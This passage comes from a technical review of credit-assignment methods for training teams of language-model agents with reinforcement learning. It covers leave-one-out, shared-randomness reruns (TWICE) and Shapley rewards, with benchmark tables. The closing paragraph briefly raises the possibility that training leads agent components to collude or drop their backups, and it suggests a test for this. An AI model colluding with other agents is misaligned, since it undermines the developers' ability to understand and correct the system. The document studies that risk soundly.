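| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | MATH500, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens with the longer limit |
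|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | not reported | 88.5% | none |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% before it collapsed | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120 million |

With the 512-token limit, C3 beat the single shared score by 8.3 percentage points, averaged over five training seeds. With the longer limit, the gap was only half a point. The untrained model already scored 88.5 percent when it had room to write, so much of the larger gain may come from learning to finish within the short limit. MAGRPO became unstable late in the longer training run and ended at 1.9 percent, but there was only one run per method, so it is hard to know how often this would happen.

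Chen, Sun and colleagues didn't train a team with rewards based on removing an agent, but they measured the effect of removal. In a team with a third agent that checked the answer, they blanked out the Reasoner's message on 150 questions. On 52 of these, the final answer depended heavily on the Reasoner's plan and different plans led to different scores. The Reasoner's presence typically changed the score on those 52 questions by 0.20, but it helped on some and hurt on others, so the average gain was only 0.02. An agent's average leave-one-out score can therefore be near zero even when its choice of message matters a lot.

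Removal changes the credit of every alternative message at a given point by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which message gets the most credit. It is therefore harmless when training compares messages written at that point, but it misleads developers who compare credit across agents.

Running the alternatives gave much better credit than predicting their value, as it did in the wildfire experiment. With four continuations per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. But reruns can be too noisy to rank early agents' messages reliably in long chains. When the researchers split the continuations in half and ranked the first agent's messages with each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a team of two, 0.15 in a team of five and 0.01 in a team of ten. The first agent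 in the longest chain only restated the problem, so its choice of words barely affected the result.

### Replaying the same luck

Much of the noise in a rerun comes from random choices unrelated to the component being judged. In the earlier example of a Thinker whose draft makes no difference, the Thinker's reward varies only because the Solver's solo attempt is a fresh sample. If the solo attempt could reuse the same random choices, the reward would always be 0.

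Language models choose each token by combining their probabilities with random numbers, so a developer can save the random numbers and reuse them. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a single search agent. Its method, TWICE, replaces one of the agent's turns, such as a search query, and reruns the later turns with the original random numbers. Reusing the numbers leaves the average credit unchanged but lowers its variance when the two runs tend to succeed or fail together.

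The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks. GRPO gives every turn the same score, and CRR reruns turns with fresh random numbers.

| Method | Tokens used in training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1× | 37.4% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with more runs | 2× | 38.1% | 42.7% |
| CRR | 1.7× | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| TWICE | 1.7× | 42.7% | 46.5% |

Doubling GRPO's tokens raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while TWICE gained 5.3 and 4.5 points with less computing power. This is direct evidence on whether a developer should use extra computing power for counterfactuals or for more ordinary runs. Credit had the wrong sign on 21.7 percent of turns with independent reruns, and on 6.9 percent when the reruns shared random numbers. TWICE also chooses which turns to rerun, which may explain part of its lead over CRR.

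Shared randomness mattered even more in the wildfire simulator. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread differently in the two versions of a step, the variance of the difference reward became 934 times as large. Almost half of the rewards were negative, even though treating a cell can never increase burning in that simulator.

The technique should also work for agent removal, but Surio and colleagues tested it only on one agent's turns. It requires search tools that return the same results each time, or saved copies of their results. It helps less when a change has large effects, because the same random numbers then lead to different words. Deleting a teammate's entire report could be such a change.

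### Shapley against a shared reward

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), He, Cai and colleagues trained teams of four or eight copies of a small language model to find pairs of contradictory statements in a collection of documents. Each team submitted one combined list. Its F1 score balances precision (the share of listed pairs that are correct) against recall (the share of real contradictions the team found).

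Shapley rewards take little compute to calculate here because the developer can score any subgroup's combined list from a finished run. When several agents report the same correct finding, each gets a share of the credit, and a wrong claim lowers the reward of the agent that made it. The table shows results on new documents after 40 training steps.

| Reward | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
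|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Each agent's own success | 7.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Shared | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley-based | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

The shared reward cut precision by about half, which isn't necessarily a mistake when teams are scored on F1. He and colleagues prove that adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 10.9 percent, a claim with a 6 percent chance of being correct is worth making. But the Shapley-based teams also had the higher F1, and the shared reward left the team of eight with a lower F1 than before training. Training on a reward that rises only with F1 shouldn't lower F1 on average, so noisy updates or poor transfer to new documents are more likely causes.

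The Shapley-based reward modified Shapley credit in two ways. A quarter of the reward was the shared score, and agents passed half of any positive credit to teammates whose messages they had cited. The test covered only 16 document collections and two training seeds.

The experiment by He and colleagues didn't include leave-one-out rewards, which might have solved much of the same problem. If one agent makes a wrong claim, removing that agent improves the list, so leave-one-out also penalises it. The two rules differ when agents report the same thing. Leave-one-out gives two agents nothing for reporting the same correct pair, and it doesn't penalise two agents that make the same mistake. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, so this could be a real advantage for Shapley, but the experiment can't show how large it is.

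### The comparison that is missing

The closest direct test of Shapley against leave-one-out is the experiment by Chen and colleagues on eight answers written by one model. Switching to leave-one-out caused the small losses in accuracy reported earlier and lowered a language-model judge's rating of the answers' diversity from 2.58 to 2.17. Leave-one-out might have been expected to increase diversity, because it gives duplicates less credit. The researchers attribute the drop to the mutual masking described earlier.

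No published experiment appears to compare exact Shapley, leave-one-out and shared rewards for a team of agents with equal computing power. Moghaddasi didn't test Shapley rewards, He and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, and the players in Chen and colleagues' experiment were not separate components. Only 6 of the 69 papers in Zhang's survey deal with credit between language-model agents. Zhang recommends testing credit methods with the same model, data, training algorithm and number of runs.

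Most of these experiments also trained a single network to play every role. The wildfire agents shared one network, as did the planner and workers, the Reasoner and Actor, and the agents looking for contradictions, so these experiments provide less evidence about components that learn separately. The clearest exception is Li and colleagues' test, which paired an OLMo 3 model with a smaller Qwen2.5 model. In that test, leave-one-out did better than the shared reward on three of five test sets and worse on two.

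None of these experiments measured whether training made components redundant or led them to collude. The team's score alone wouldn't show this, but a developer could check by removing components one at a time and in pairs, before and after training. If removing a single component lowered the score more after training than before, while the full team's score stayed the same, the team would have lost its backups.
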